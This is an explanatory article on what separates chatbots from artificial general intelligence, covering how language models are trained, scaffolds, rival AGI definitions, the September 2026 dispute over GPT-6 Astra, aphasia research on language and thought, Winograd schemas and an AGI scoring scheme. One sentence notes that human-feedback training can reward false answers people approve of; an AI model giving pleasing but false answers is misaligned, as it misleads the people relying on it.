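# What separates chatbots from artificial general intelligence: language, memory, planning and other abilities

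## What is a chatbot, what is AGI, and what is being compared?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made the word familiar, and its main rivals are Claude (from Anthropic) and Gemini (from Google). Each is built on a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about where the threshold for AGI lies, and even about whether today's chatbots have already reached it.

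### How developers make a chatbot

A neural network is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions or trillions of adjustable numbers that start out random. Developers split a vast body of text (books, websites, computer code) into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and run the network over it. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that came next had probability p, the error at that position is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold much of the information in the text.

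The right next word can depend on a fact, as in "the capital of Mongolia is", or on arithmetic, as in a half-finished sum. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers next-word prediction special because doing it well demands considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

A network at this stage mostly just continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since questions often come in lists. Developers use human feedback to train it to answer instead. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and a second network learns to predict those preferences. Further training then adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. This training gives a chatbot its politeness and much of its tendency to follow instructions. Because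 the method rewards answers that people approve of, it can reward false ones.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) on problems that a program can check, such as a mathematics exercise with a known answer or a coding task with automatic tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that passed. Nobody has to mark the answers by hand, so developers can do this on an enormous scale. Models trained this way learn to write out long intermediate steps before they answer, trying an approach, catching a mistake and starting again. Developers call these reasoning models. The method works best where a program can check the answers, which may affect what the finished model is good at. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, suspected in *Hot take on GPT-6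 Astra* that the model OpenAI had just released would do best in such verifiable domains, as other recent models had.

### What happens when someone uses one

Once a chatbot is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. A user's message goes into the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and adds it to the window, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The model can therefore draw only on what is in its weights from training and what is in the window. Context windows have become very large. In one test reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for that model, it scored 96.3% at retrieving items from between half a million and a million tokens of text, the length of several long novels.

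A bare language model can only produce output for other software to use. To search the web or book a table, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model (many developers say "harness"). In a common arrangement, the model writes a request in an agreed format, say for a web search; the scaffold runs the search and pastes the results into the context window; and the model continues. If the requests are instead to run code or click a button, and the loop runs for an hour, the chatbot has become an agent, a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions. Many products that people still call chatbots now work like this for at least some tasks. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) describes a demonstration video in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it also searched for food and booked a tennis court. A scaffold can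 also extend the model's memory. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up and search the earlier windows, whereas previous models had only a compressed summary.

This makes it hard to say what "the model" can do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with a plain scaffold and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, ARC Prize chose a plain scaffold because it makes a model's shortcomings more visible and comparisons fairer, whereas commercial developers tune the scaffold to each model. Both scores are legitimate, but the higher one matters more to customers, who get the model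 together with its scaffold, and the lower one to anyone who wants to know how a model manages with little help.

### What the strongest models could do in September 2026

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. It also found and used two previously unknown software vulnerabilities during a security test. OpenAI's launch page also gives it lower scores of 41.4% on AutomationBench, a benchmark of professional work, and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, one of OpenAI's biology tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% on AutomationBench but beat Astra by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test. Everyday experience was also mixed. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg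 (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6, had moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but only while he sat "babysitting it for three hours". Lists of failures go out of date quickly. Early in 2026 Benjamin Todd wrote in *Do we already have AGI?* that the best models could not beat a children's Pokémon game, but by September GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed using only the image on the screen. Todd also listed managing any project that takes more than a couple of days and learning from experience beyond the context window as things the models could not do.

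### Three kinds of AGI definition

People first used the term AGI to distinguish it from "narrow" AI, such as a program that can only play chess. Generality comes in degrees, as Todd points out, so any threshold is arbitrary. Most people who define AGI set the threshold at the human level, but they disagree about what a machine has to match.

One family of definitions is based on cognitive ability. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) call a system AGI if it can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide intelligence into ten abilities and score each. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 57% in total. They leave out physical skill and say they are measuring human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". Researchers at Google DeepMind instead compare AI with people who are skilled at the task, and call a system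 "competent AGI" when it reaches the median of that group on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI by the work it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*). This definition does not depend on how the system thinks. A machine that did most of the world's paid work but could not keep a musical beat would meet it, but would lose marks on the tests used by Hendrycks and colleagues, which include rhythm.

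ARC Prize, a foundation whose tests grew out of the work of the AI researcher François Chollet, defines AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Under this definition, a system is measured by how little experience it needs to master something new, and knowledge gained in training does not count by itself.

GPT-6 Astra shows how much these definitions of AGI can differ in practice. On ARC-AGI-3, with the more helpful scaffold, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it surpassed people by ARC Prize's own measure of learning efficiency. The same model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is hard to reconcile with outperforming humans at most paid work. Bauschard likewise concludes that the public evidence shows rapid learning but does not yet show superiority at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize declined to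 call Astra AGI even by its own definition, because the puzzle games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. OpenAI's table gives no human scores for the professional benchmarks, so it shows that Astra is unreliable at this work but not how it compares with a human worker.

### The September 2026 dispute

Astra's release started a public argument about AGI in which hardly anyone used the same definition. On 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. According to Fried, he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes a report in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term had once mattered contractually in OpenAI's agreement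 with Microsoft, but by then it no longer did. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced on social media that AGI had arrived. Roytburg recalls that in March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. No AI had done that by September, and Huang left the definition out of his post. He wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

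Marcus's objection was not only about motive. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". On the day of the launch, Marcus had called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance, but he predicted "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and insisted that success on ARC-AGI, despite the name, proves nothing about AGI. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, had earlier made a similar point in reply to an essay in *Nature*, arguing that high benchmark scores are not the same as flexibility in the real world.

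Marcus has used definitions of AGI that set different bars. He co-wrote the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, which takes a well-educated adult as its standard. He also has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, on ten tasks that include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Forrester, a consultancy, accuses him of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence by shifting from the definition to the bet. But the bet dates from the end of 2024, before the paper, which appeared in October 2025. Forrester does have a point that the bet sets a higher bar, because hardly any well-educated adult could write such a screenplay. Forrester then declared that AGI had arrived, using criteria it had published in August 2025, which require a system to learn new skills, collaborate, and build its own software tools. It judged that Astra only just met the learning criterion, because "the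 learning dies with the run".

Other researchers define AGI differently. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas dates it to the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could already do things outside their training. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the whole internet first, and no current model comes close to that standard. Almost none of these people disagree about what Astra did, and most of their claims can be true together if each is read with its own definition of AGI. The exception is the claim that Astra meets OpenAI's charter, which nothing published in September supports. One factual disagreement remains, over whether skill in closed, checkable tasks will carry over to open-ended ones.

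### Missing parts and the difficulty of adding them

Arguments about chatbots and AGI easily confuse which components (abilities such as memory, planning or perception) a chatbot lacks with how hard those components are to add. Tests can settle the first question, at least for a named model on a given date, but their scores are little help in answering the second. A chatbot might wholly lack an ability that a few months of ordinary engineering could add, yet score 90% on one that no known method can improve further.

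People most often confuse the two when they discuss scaffolds. Todd describes a common claim that the raw intelligence for AGI already exists and only the right scaffold is missing. He doubts this because some of the gaps look to him like gaps in raw skill. He adds that even if the claim were true, building the scaffold would be a large part of the work, and AGI will not have arrived until somebody has built it.

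For example, in October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories. Eleven months later, Astra could keep notes and search its earlier context windows, without any change to its weights. People who think notes are enough will conclude that software has already supplied much of the missing ability with little effort. Others think real learning has to change the weights, so they will say the ability is as absent as it was in 2025 and that adding it may take a method nobody has found.

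## How much of intelligence does mastery of language supply?

Mastering the language of a subject can mean talking about it fluently or being able to answer any question about it correctly. A person can talk fluently about bridges without knowing why they stay up, but answering any question about them correctly would require a good deal of engineering knowledge. Much of the disagreement about language models comes from confusing these two meanings. Researchers who think language is most of the problem of AGI usually mean the ability to answer correctly, while those who think it is a thin layer on top of intelligence usually mean fluency.

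### The case that language is most of the problem

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Typing hides the machine's body and voice, which Turing considered irrelevant, but lets the interrogator ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions included a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. A machine would need more than fluency to pass, because the interrogator could ask it to solve problems like the one in chess.

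Later researchers made a related claim when they called certain problems "AI-complete", meaning that any machine able to solve one of them would need general intelligence and could therefore solve the rest. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with the NP-complete problems of complexity theory, and understanding ordinary language was a standard example. To translate "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large" into French, a translator has to decide what "it" refers to, because the French word for trophy is masculine and the word for suitcase is feminine. Grammar doesn't settle this, so the translator has to know how objects fit into containers. Other sentences require some knowledge of law, cooking or jealousy, so it seemed that a perfect translator would have to know roughly what people know.

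The analogy with complexity theory was loose, though. Proving that a problem is NP-complete requires an explicit procedure for converting every problem in a large class into that one. Nobody had such a procedure for language understanding, so calling it "AI-complete" was little more than a hunch about its difficulty. Language models now translate routinely, so anyone who believed translation was AI-complete has to conclude either that these models have most of general intelligence or that translation needed less of it than people thought.

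A newer argument starts from the fact that developers train language models to predict the next word. Suppose that in a story Anna puts her keys in a drawer and goes out. While she is away, Ben moves them to his coat. The next sentence begins "Anna came back and looked for her keys in the". A model that has only learned which words tend to occur near "keys" will spread probability over many words, while one that tracks where the keys are will favor "coat". To give "drawer" a high probability, a model has to track what Anna believes as well.

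The mathematics of training supports the same conclusion. If P stands for the true probabilities of the next token and Q for the model's, the average error is H(P) + D(P‖Q). H(P) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which training cannot change. D(P‖Q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they match. So a model can reduce its error only by bringing Q closer to P, and P depends on everything that influenced the writer, including facts about the world and about other people's minds. According to Cal Newport, in *When it Comes to AI*, the journalist James Somers found that the mechanics of next-token prediction resemble thinking, if thinking is defined as using a "compressed model of the world" to predict what will happen.

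This argument has a gap, because the formula describes where training would end up with unlimited data and an unlimited network. A real model reduces its error wherever that is easiest, and words that depend on what Anna believes make up a tiny share of any text. A model might greatly reduce its error by learning grammar and stock phrases before it needed to represent any situation. Learning to predict text also doesn't require a model to learn things that leave no trace in writing.

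In 2022, before most of the public had used a chatbot, the blogger Philosophy Bear imagined a system with the fluency of OpenAI's GPT-3 and the question-answering ability of Google's PaLM. *Language models are nearly AGIs but we don't notice it* argued that this system would be an AGI if it could also keep adding to its long-term memory as it read, because it could then make a reasonable attempt at almost any task that a person could do through a text console. On this view, being unable to see or hear would not disqualify it, since Helen Keller could do neither and was undoubtedly a general intelligence.

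One reader of the essay objected that a person with amnesia is still generally intelligent, so perhaps even the missing memory was unnecessary. Another thought the biggest gap was agency, since a system that only answers prompts never decides what to do next. Keller's example shows only that general intelligence does not require sight or hearing. She learned language through touch, while the imagined system had no senses. The claim that only memory was missing was also too generous, even for work done entirely in text, because the models of 2022 were poor at reasoning through many steps.

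But the essay was right about breadth, and others have since based their whole argument on it. In January 2026 the writer Robin Sloan, quoted by Willison (2026), declared that "generality has been achieved", arguing that every earlier landmark in AI had been built for one purpose. Soon afterwards, a commentary in *Nature* argued that language models count as AGI if we judge them as we judge people, without demanding perfection. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces that argument to functionalism, the theory of mind in which behaviour is what counts, and which underlies much thinking about AI since Turing.

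### The Winograd schema challenge

The sentence about the trophy comes from a test that Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, designed to find out whether a program understands what it reads. He wanted something easier to mark than the Turing test and harder to cheat at. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern helped to create the test, Vid Kocijan helped to beat it, and Gary Marcus is another coauthor of the paper.

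A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The program receives one sentence of the pair, chosen at random, and must identify what the pronoun refers to. A simple rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets one sentence right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. To get both right, a program must use the changed word, which seemed to require some knowledge of sizes and containers.

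Levesque also excluded pairs solvable by word association. This rules out "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast," because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Understanding the remaining sentences requires knowledge of stacking sacks, seeing past pillars and feeling ungrateful. People get about 95% right, usually without noticing that they had to work anything out.

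For several years programs did badly. In the only formal contest, held in 2016, the best of six entries scored 58% on sixty related pronoun problems. Most of the others contained hand-written knowledge that fitted the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original collection to 2018, at 57.1%. Scores then rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. Philosophy Bear put PaLM's score in 2022 at about 96%.

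Developers built the systems that succeeded by taking a language model already trained on a vast amount of text and training it further on similar pronoun problems. The systems had no special components for handling size or containment. A common way to get an answer from such a model is to replace the pronoun with each candidate and compare the probabilities. If "the trophy is too large" is more probable in that sentence than "the suitcase is too large", the program answers "the trophy".

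Kocijan and colleagues concluded that success on the schemas is "not a surrogate for the ability to do commonsense reasoning". Some of the test sentences were easier than their creators had realised. In one, a storm brings a tree down through the roof of a house, and the owner must have "it" repaired. A model can choose the roof simply because people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. Other researchers had found 37 such sentences among the 273 in the standard set. Yanai Elazar and co-workers also attributed the high scores to lenient scoring and to answers that had leaked into the models' huge training texts. When they corrected for these problems, the scores dropped significantly. Models that picked the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for it.

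Philosophy Bear drew the opposite conclusion from the same scores, arguing that a model that does as well as people on a test of common sense has shown common sense, and that insisting on 100% is special pleading. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine meets the old definition. But Hofstadter had objected to this test before any machine passed it. In February 2011 he warned Davis by email that engineers would find clever brute-force techniques for solving the schemas without making progress on understanding. A year later another researcher asked the test's creators whether a program that passed would really convince them of its intelligence, and when programs did pass, they were not convinced.

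The flawed sentences cannot explain the whole result. A program that solved all 37 by association and guessed at the remaining 236 would score about 57%, well short of 90%. The models must have learned something more from text, even if some of it was subtler association and some was leakage. The creators had believed that a system able to use such varied knowledge would know much more besides and could acquire the rest, which is the idea of AI-completeness on a small scale. That inference failed, because the language models of 2019 could resolve the pronouns and still write nonsense a paragraph later.

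### Reasoning without language

The opposing case draws on people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all ability to produce or understand words because of a stroke or other damage to the left side of the brain. Evelina Fedorenko, a cognitive scientist at MIT, told Scientific American that researchers can still test how these people think if they give all the instructions without words.

In July 2026, her group published one of the strictest of these tests, *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026), which studied two people with severe aphasia, S.A. and G.S. Both scored at or near chance on tests of grammar and had marked difficulty working out who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". The researchers showed them lists of numbers that a hidden rule had transformed, such as 5, 7 turning into 7, 5, 7, and asked them to find the rule and apply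 it to new lists. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, which is in the normal range. On a standard test in which people complete a pattern of shapes, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, which is 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages and puts both in roughly the top 4%.

The same paper reports brain scans of healthy adults. The researchers first located each person's language areas by finding where reading sentences produced more activity than reading lists of made-up words. They then compared easy and hard deductions that used nearly the same words. An easy one was concluding that a block is not yellow from "If the block is large, then it is not yellow" and "The block is large". A harder one was concluding that the block is not large from the same rule and "The block is yellow". The language areas were active in both cases, since people had to read the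 sentences, but the harder deduction produced additional activity only in other parts of the brain. Finding number rules raised activity in the language areas slightly, though reading sentences had an effect more than four times as large.

In an interview for Nautilus' *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?* (2026), Fedorenko said that people with severe aphasia lose the ability to translate their thoughts into language and to infer meanings from other people's words. She added that inner speech cannot be essential to complex thought, because a fair number of people report never having any.

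Two patients are a small sample, but a few clear cases are enough to show that someone with severe aphasia can reason well. A more important limit is that S.A. and G.S. had used language normally for decades before they fell ill. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) raises this objection to the whole line of work, arguing that separate mechanisms in an adult brain do not show that language and thought developed separately. Kean and colleagues agree that their study leaves open what language contributes when children learn to reason. They also accept that words can help people learn abstract ideas and keep track of intermediate results. The philosopher Guy Dove told Zimmer (2024) that Fedorenko and her colleagues were going too far in separating language from thought. There is strong evidence that an adult can reason without working language,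 but much weaker evidence that someone could become a good reasoner without ever having had language.

Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, including Fedorenko, turned this brain research into a way of assessing AI in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). They distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional linguistic competence, which is the ability to understand and use language in the world. Formal competence includes knowing which sounds can make up a word and that "the keys on the cabinet" goes with "are". Functional competence also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, the ability to follow a changing situation, and a sense of what other people think and mean. The story about Anna's keys tests functional competence, because the wrong continuation, "coat", is still grammatical.

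By this measure, the models of early 2023 were surprisingly good at the formal part and unreliable at the functional part. Mahowald and colleagues noted that good functional performance often required special fine-tuning or a connection to outside software. The distinction remains useful whatever the brain scans turn out to mean, because the word "language" covers both kinds of mastery.

### Does a network have to divide the work as a brain does?

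In November 2025 Benjamin Riley, who runs a venture called Cognitive Resonance, used the brain research in an essay for The Verge to argue that the AI industry was on the wrong track. In a passage that Futurism quotes, he writes that human thinking is "largely independent of human language", and so there is little reason to expect better models of language to become intelligent.

The blogger rollofthedice2 replied in *The Larger Language Mistake* that even when two abilities occupy separate parts of the brain, the products of one can carry information about the other. People use language to pass on their thoughts, so the structure of those thoughts shapes what they write, and a system that learns from the writing can recover some of that structure. This is compatible with Fedorenko's view that language reflects the sophistication of human thought but does not give rise to it.

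The name "language model" is also misleading. Developers train these models on computer code, algebra and proofs as well as prose, and Kean and colleagues cite several brain-imaging studies in which reading code or doing arithmetic did not engage people's language areas. So much of what a language model learns to predict is material that the human language network does not handle. A model that had learned only the material this network handles would be far less capable than the ones people use.

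Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, examined which parts of five models perform ten tasks, half of them formal and half functional. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do the task by itself, generally no more than 5% of the whole. To check a circuit, they gave the model a phrase such as "The keys on the cabinet" and overwrote everything outside the circuit with activity recorded from "The key on the cabinet". If the model still continued with "are", the circuit was sufficient for the task.

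If a network were organised like Fedorenko's picture of the brain, its circuits for formal tasks would share many parts with each other and few with its circuits for functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues found little overlap between formal and functional circuits, but they also found little among the formal circuits themselves, so there was no single language network. A different measure showed a weaker division, in which a circuit for one formal task could do other formal tasks better than it could do functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues add that the picture of the brain is itself somewhat controversial, partly because it relies so heavily on one type of scan.

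Some neuroscientists have proposed that language models work on the same principles as the brain's language system, because activity in the models can predict activity in the brain. Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, objects that such a match does not by itself identify a shared mechanism. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, describes a scanning study which suggests that models organise the meaning of a sentence differently from people when the meaning depends on word order, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Models can evidently produce fluent language without being organised like a human brain, so it is risky to infer what they cannot do from how the brain is organised. Riley's argument depends on that inference.

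Reasoning models are better evidence because they show what happened when developers set out to improve a functional ability. In MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, in November 2025, Fedorenko said that until recently she had thought neural networks that could reason were a long way off. Developers then used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which did much better at mathematics and programming than earlier models.

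Fedorenko and her colleague Andrea Gregor de Varda gave the same seven types of problem to human volunteers and to models that generate text before answering. They timed the people to the millisecond and counted the tokens the models produced before answering. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, while puzzles about inferring how one coloured grid turns into another took the most of both. The same problems could be hard for very different mechanisms, so this does not show that the models reason as people do. De Varda pointed out that the intermediate text often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right. He takes this as a sign that the real computation happens in some abstract form inside the network, and that the models, like people, are probably not thinking in language.

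This episode partly supports both sides. Text prediction alone had left reasoning weak, and strengthening it took another kind of training, much as Mahowald and colleagues had suggested. But developers applied that training to the network that text prediction had produced, and did not have to build a separate reasoning system. Reinforcement learning of this kind can only strengthen successes that already happen occasionally, because a model that never solves a problem never earns a reward. The network must therefore have already had some ability to reason, though one too unreliable to be of much use. This makes it hard to maintain that language training supplied only a small part of the ability to solve abstract problems with checkable answers. That view is easier to defend for abilities that people rarely put into words, or that no program can grade.

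### What evolution took longest to build

Roboticists had their own reasons for thinking that language was the easy part. In the 1980s Hans Moravec observed that computers could already do well at intelligence tests and board games but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving, which became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has refined animals' perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so thoroughly that people do not notice how difficult these skills are. Abstract thought, in his view, evolved recently and feels hard because we are bad at it.

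In papers from around 1990, Rodney Brooks, then at MIT, argued from the timing of evolution that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can get around in the world and react to it. By his reckoning, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form only 2.5 million years ago. Writing is about 5,000 years old. Everything distinctively human therefore fits into less than a thousandth of the history of life. Brooks built insect-like robots instead of programs that reasoned.

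The argument is weakest where it infers how hard an ability is to build from how long it took to evolve. Natural selection does not work towards a goal, so an ability may appear late because it is hard to build or because it was no use until something else changed. An engineer can aim directly for the ability and does not need every intermediate version to survive.

The order in which computers acquired human abilities does not match the abilities' evolutionary age very well either. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, as Moravec would have expected. But in 2015, according to Scientific American's account of the moving definition of intelligence, a vision model beat estimated human performance at classifying objects in pictures. No program could hold a decent conversation until several years later, although vision evolved long before speech. Classifying pictures is only a small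 part of what animals do with their eyes, however, and controlling a body is a separate problem. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, still holds that machines will need a world model learned from something richer than text.

Another reading of language models' success preserves part of what Moravec and Brooks said. Everyone who ever wrote anything had a body and a brain that took evolution all that time to produce. A model trained on their writing gets some of the results without repeating the work. If so, machines acquired language easily because people had already done the hard part, and they gained only what people had written down. Many books explain how to ride a bicycle, for example, but none records the muscle movements.

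### Rich Sutton's "quarter"

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, said in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast recorded in 2026, that skilful use of language is an important part of intelligence, "like 20 percent or a quarter". He called language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" that nobody had anticipated, but complained that people treat them as the whole of AI.

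Sutton did not explain the figure, and he probably did not calculate it, but elsewhere in the conversation he gave reasons for thinking that so much is missing. A language model's weights do not change while people use it, so in his view it has stopped learning. He also said that nobody has yet built a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it. Programs can plan in chess or formal mathematics, he argued, because the rules are known in advance. Another of his reasons is that animals manage without language. Nobody tells a child which muscles to move to say "Paris", and a squirrel will get into a bird feeder whatever obstacles the owner puts in its way.

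Sutton earlier challenged the central argument for text prediction. As the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summarises it, a language model learns what a person would say next, which is different from learning what would happen next. Patel answers that imitation and learning from experience are continuous and complementary. The development of reasoning models supports him, since they first learned to imitate human text and then built on that through trial and error. Sutton's distinction still matters where people's descriptions of the world are wrong or missing. A model that has only read about an untried experiment can report what people expect to happen, but somebody has to run the experiment to find out whether they are right.

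Sutton's remark about planning is too sweeping. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero learned to play chess and Go by building its own model of how each game worked and planning with it. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder at Oak Lab, a company that aims to build continually learning agents, made a narrower claim during the podcast. He said that no system has planned with abstractions it discovered for itself. Both men have a commercial interest in the shortcomings of language models, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang has one in the models' success.

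None of these reasons supports a particular fraction. The weights, for example, would stay fixed even if language made up nine tenths of intelligence. The squirrel example comes closest to supporting a low number, because it shows how much an animal can do without language. One of the hosts objected that squirrels cannot prove theorems, and Sutton replied that people differ from other animals only in degree. His "quarter" is therefore a share of everything that minds do, including climbing and jumping. Philosophy Bear had counted only what a person can do through a keyboard, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skill out of their definition of AGI. By either of those standards, language would account for more of intelligence than it does by Sutton's, even if they all agreed about what every model can do.

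## How is the distance to AGI scored?

Sutton showed no calculation for his "quarter". In their October 2025 definition of AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues assigned 10% of general intelligence to each of ten abilities, one of which is reading and writing. A model's AGI score is the sum of the points it earns, and 100% counts as AGI. GPT-5 scored 57%, up from 27% for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

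### Where the ten abilities come from

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Its main tool is factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For instance, if people who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on history tests, the two kinds of test probably draw on a common ability.

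After a century of such studies, the theory has three levels. The bottom level consists of dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of words. The middle level consists of broad abilities, such as visual processing. The top level is a single general factor, called g, which reflects that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do better than average on the others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, says that one factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores.

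The theory does not require exactly ten abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities from an influential review, including smell, touch and bodily coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the physical ones and adapted the rest for machines.

### How a model earns points

Each ability is divided into tasks worth one to four points, and for many tasks the definition sets a pass mark on an existing test. A model can earn one point for reading by scoring more than 85% on a large collection of Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles once thought to require common sense. It earns two points for science by getting the top grade in American school-leaving exams in two of three sciences. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned the four points for not making things up, which go to a model that, without looking anything up, gives false answers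 to fewer than 5% of a set of short factual questions.

Four of the ten points for reasoning depend on Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote two private sets, so that no model could have seen the answers in training, and presented them as both pictures and verbal descriptions. For each format, a model gets no points if it does worse than the median person, one if it does better, and two if it reaches the top tenth. GPT-5 earned two of the four points.

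The tests of memory storage are easy for people. A tester might give the model a phone number and ask for it again after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The tester has to ask in a new session with external tools switched off, so a model whose weights stay fixed has nowhere to store the number.

| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
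| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
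| Visual processing | Work out which flat shape folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk, or repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The score rises in jumps because points depend on pass marks. The two points for visual reasoning require more than 80% on each of five tests, one of which is reading clock faces, so a model that fails only the clock test gets zero, as does a model that cannot see. In image and video perception, mastering any one of five skills earns two points, and mastering all five earns the other two. The 57% is therefore a count of thresholds crossed and does not mean 57% of an adult's ability.

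Grading also takes judgement. The definition describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, partly because developers sometimes train models on material very close to a known test. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions to catch this, and they usually treat a good benchmark result as necessary but not sufficient for a point. They accept that graders could arrive at different totals.

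Nobody appears to have published an AGI score for any model released in 2026. In August the definition's website, which Hendrycks and colleagues maintain, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* used the scores from the 2025 table. The 57% figure is out of date as a measure of the distance to AGI because it is the score for GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

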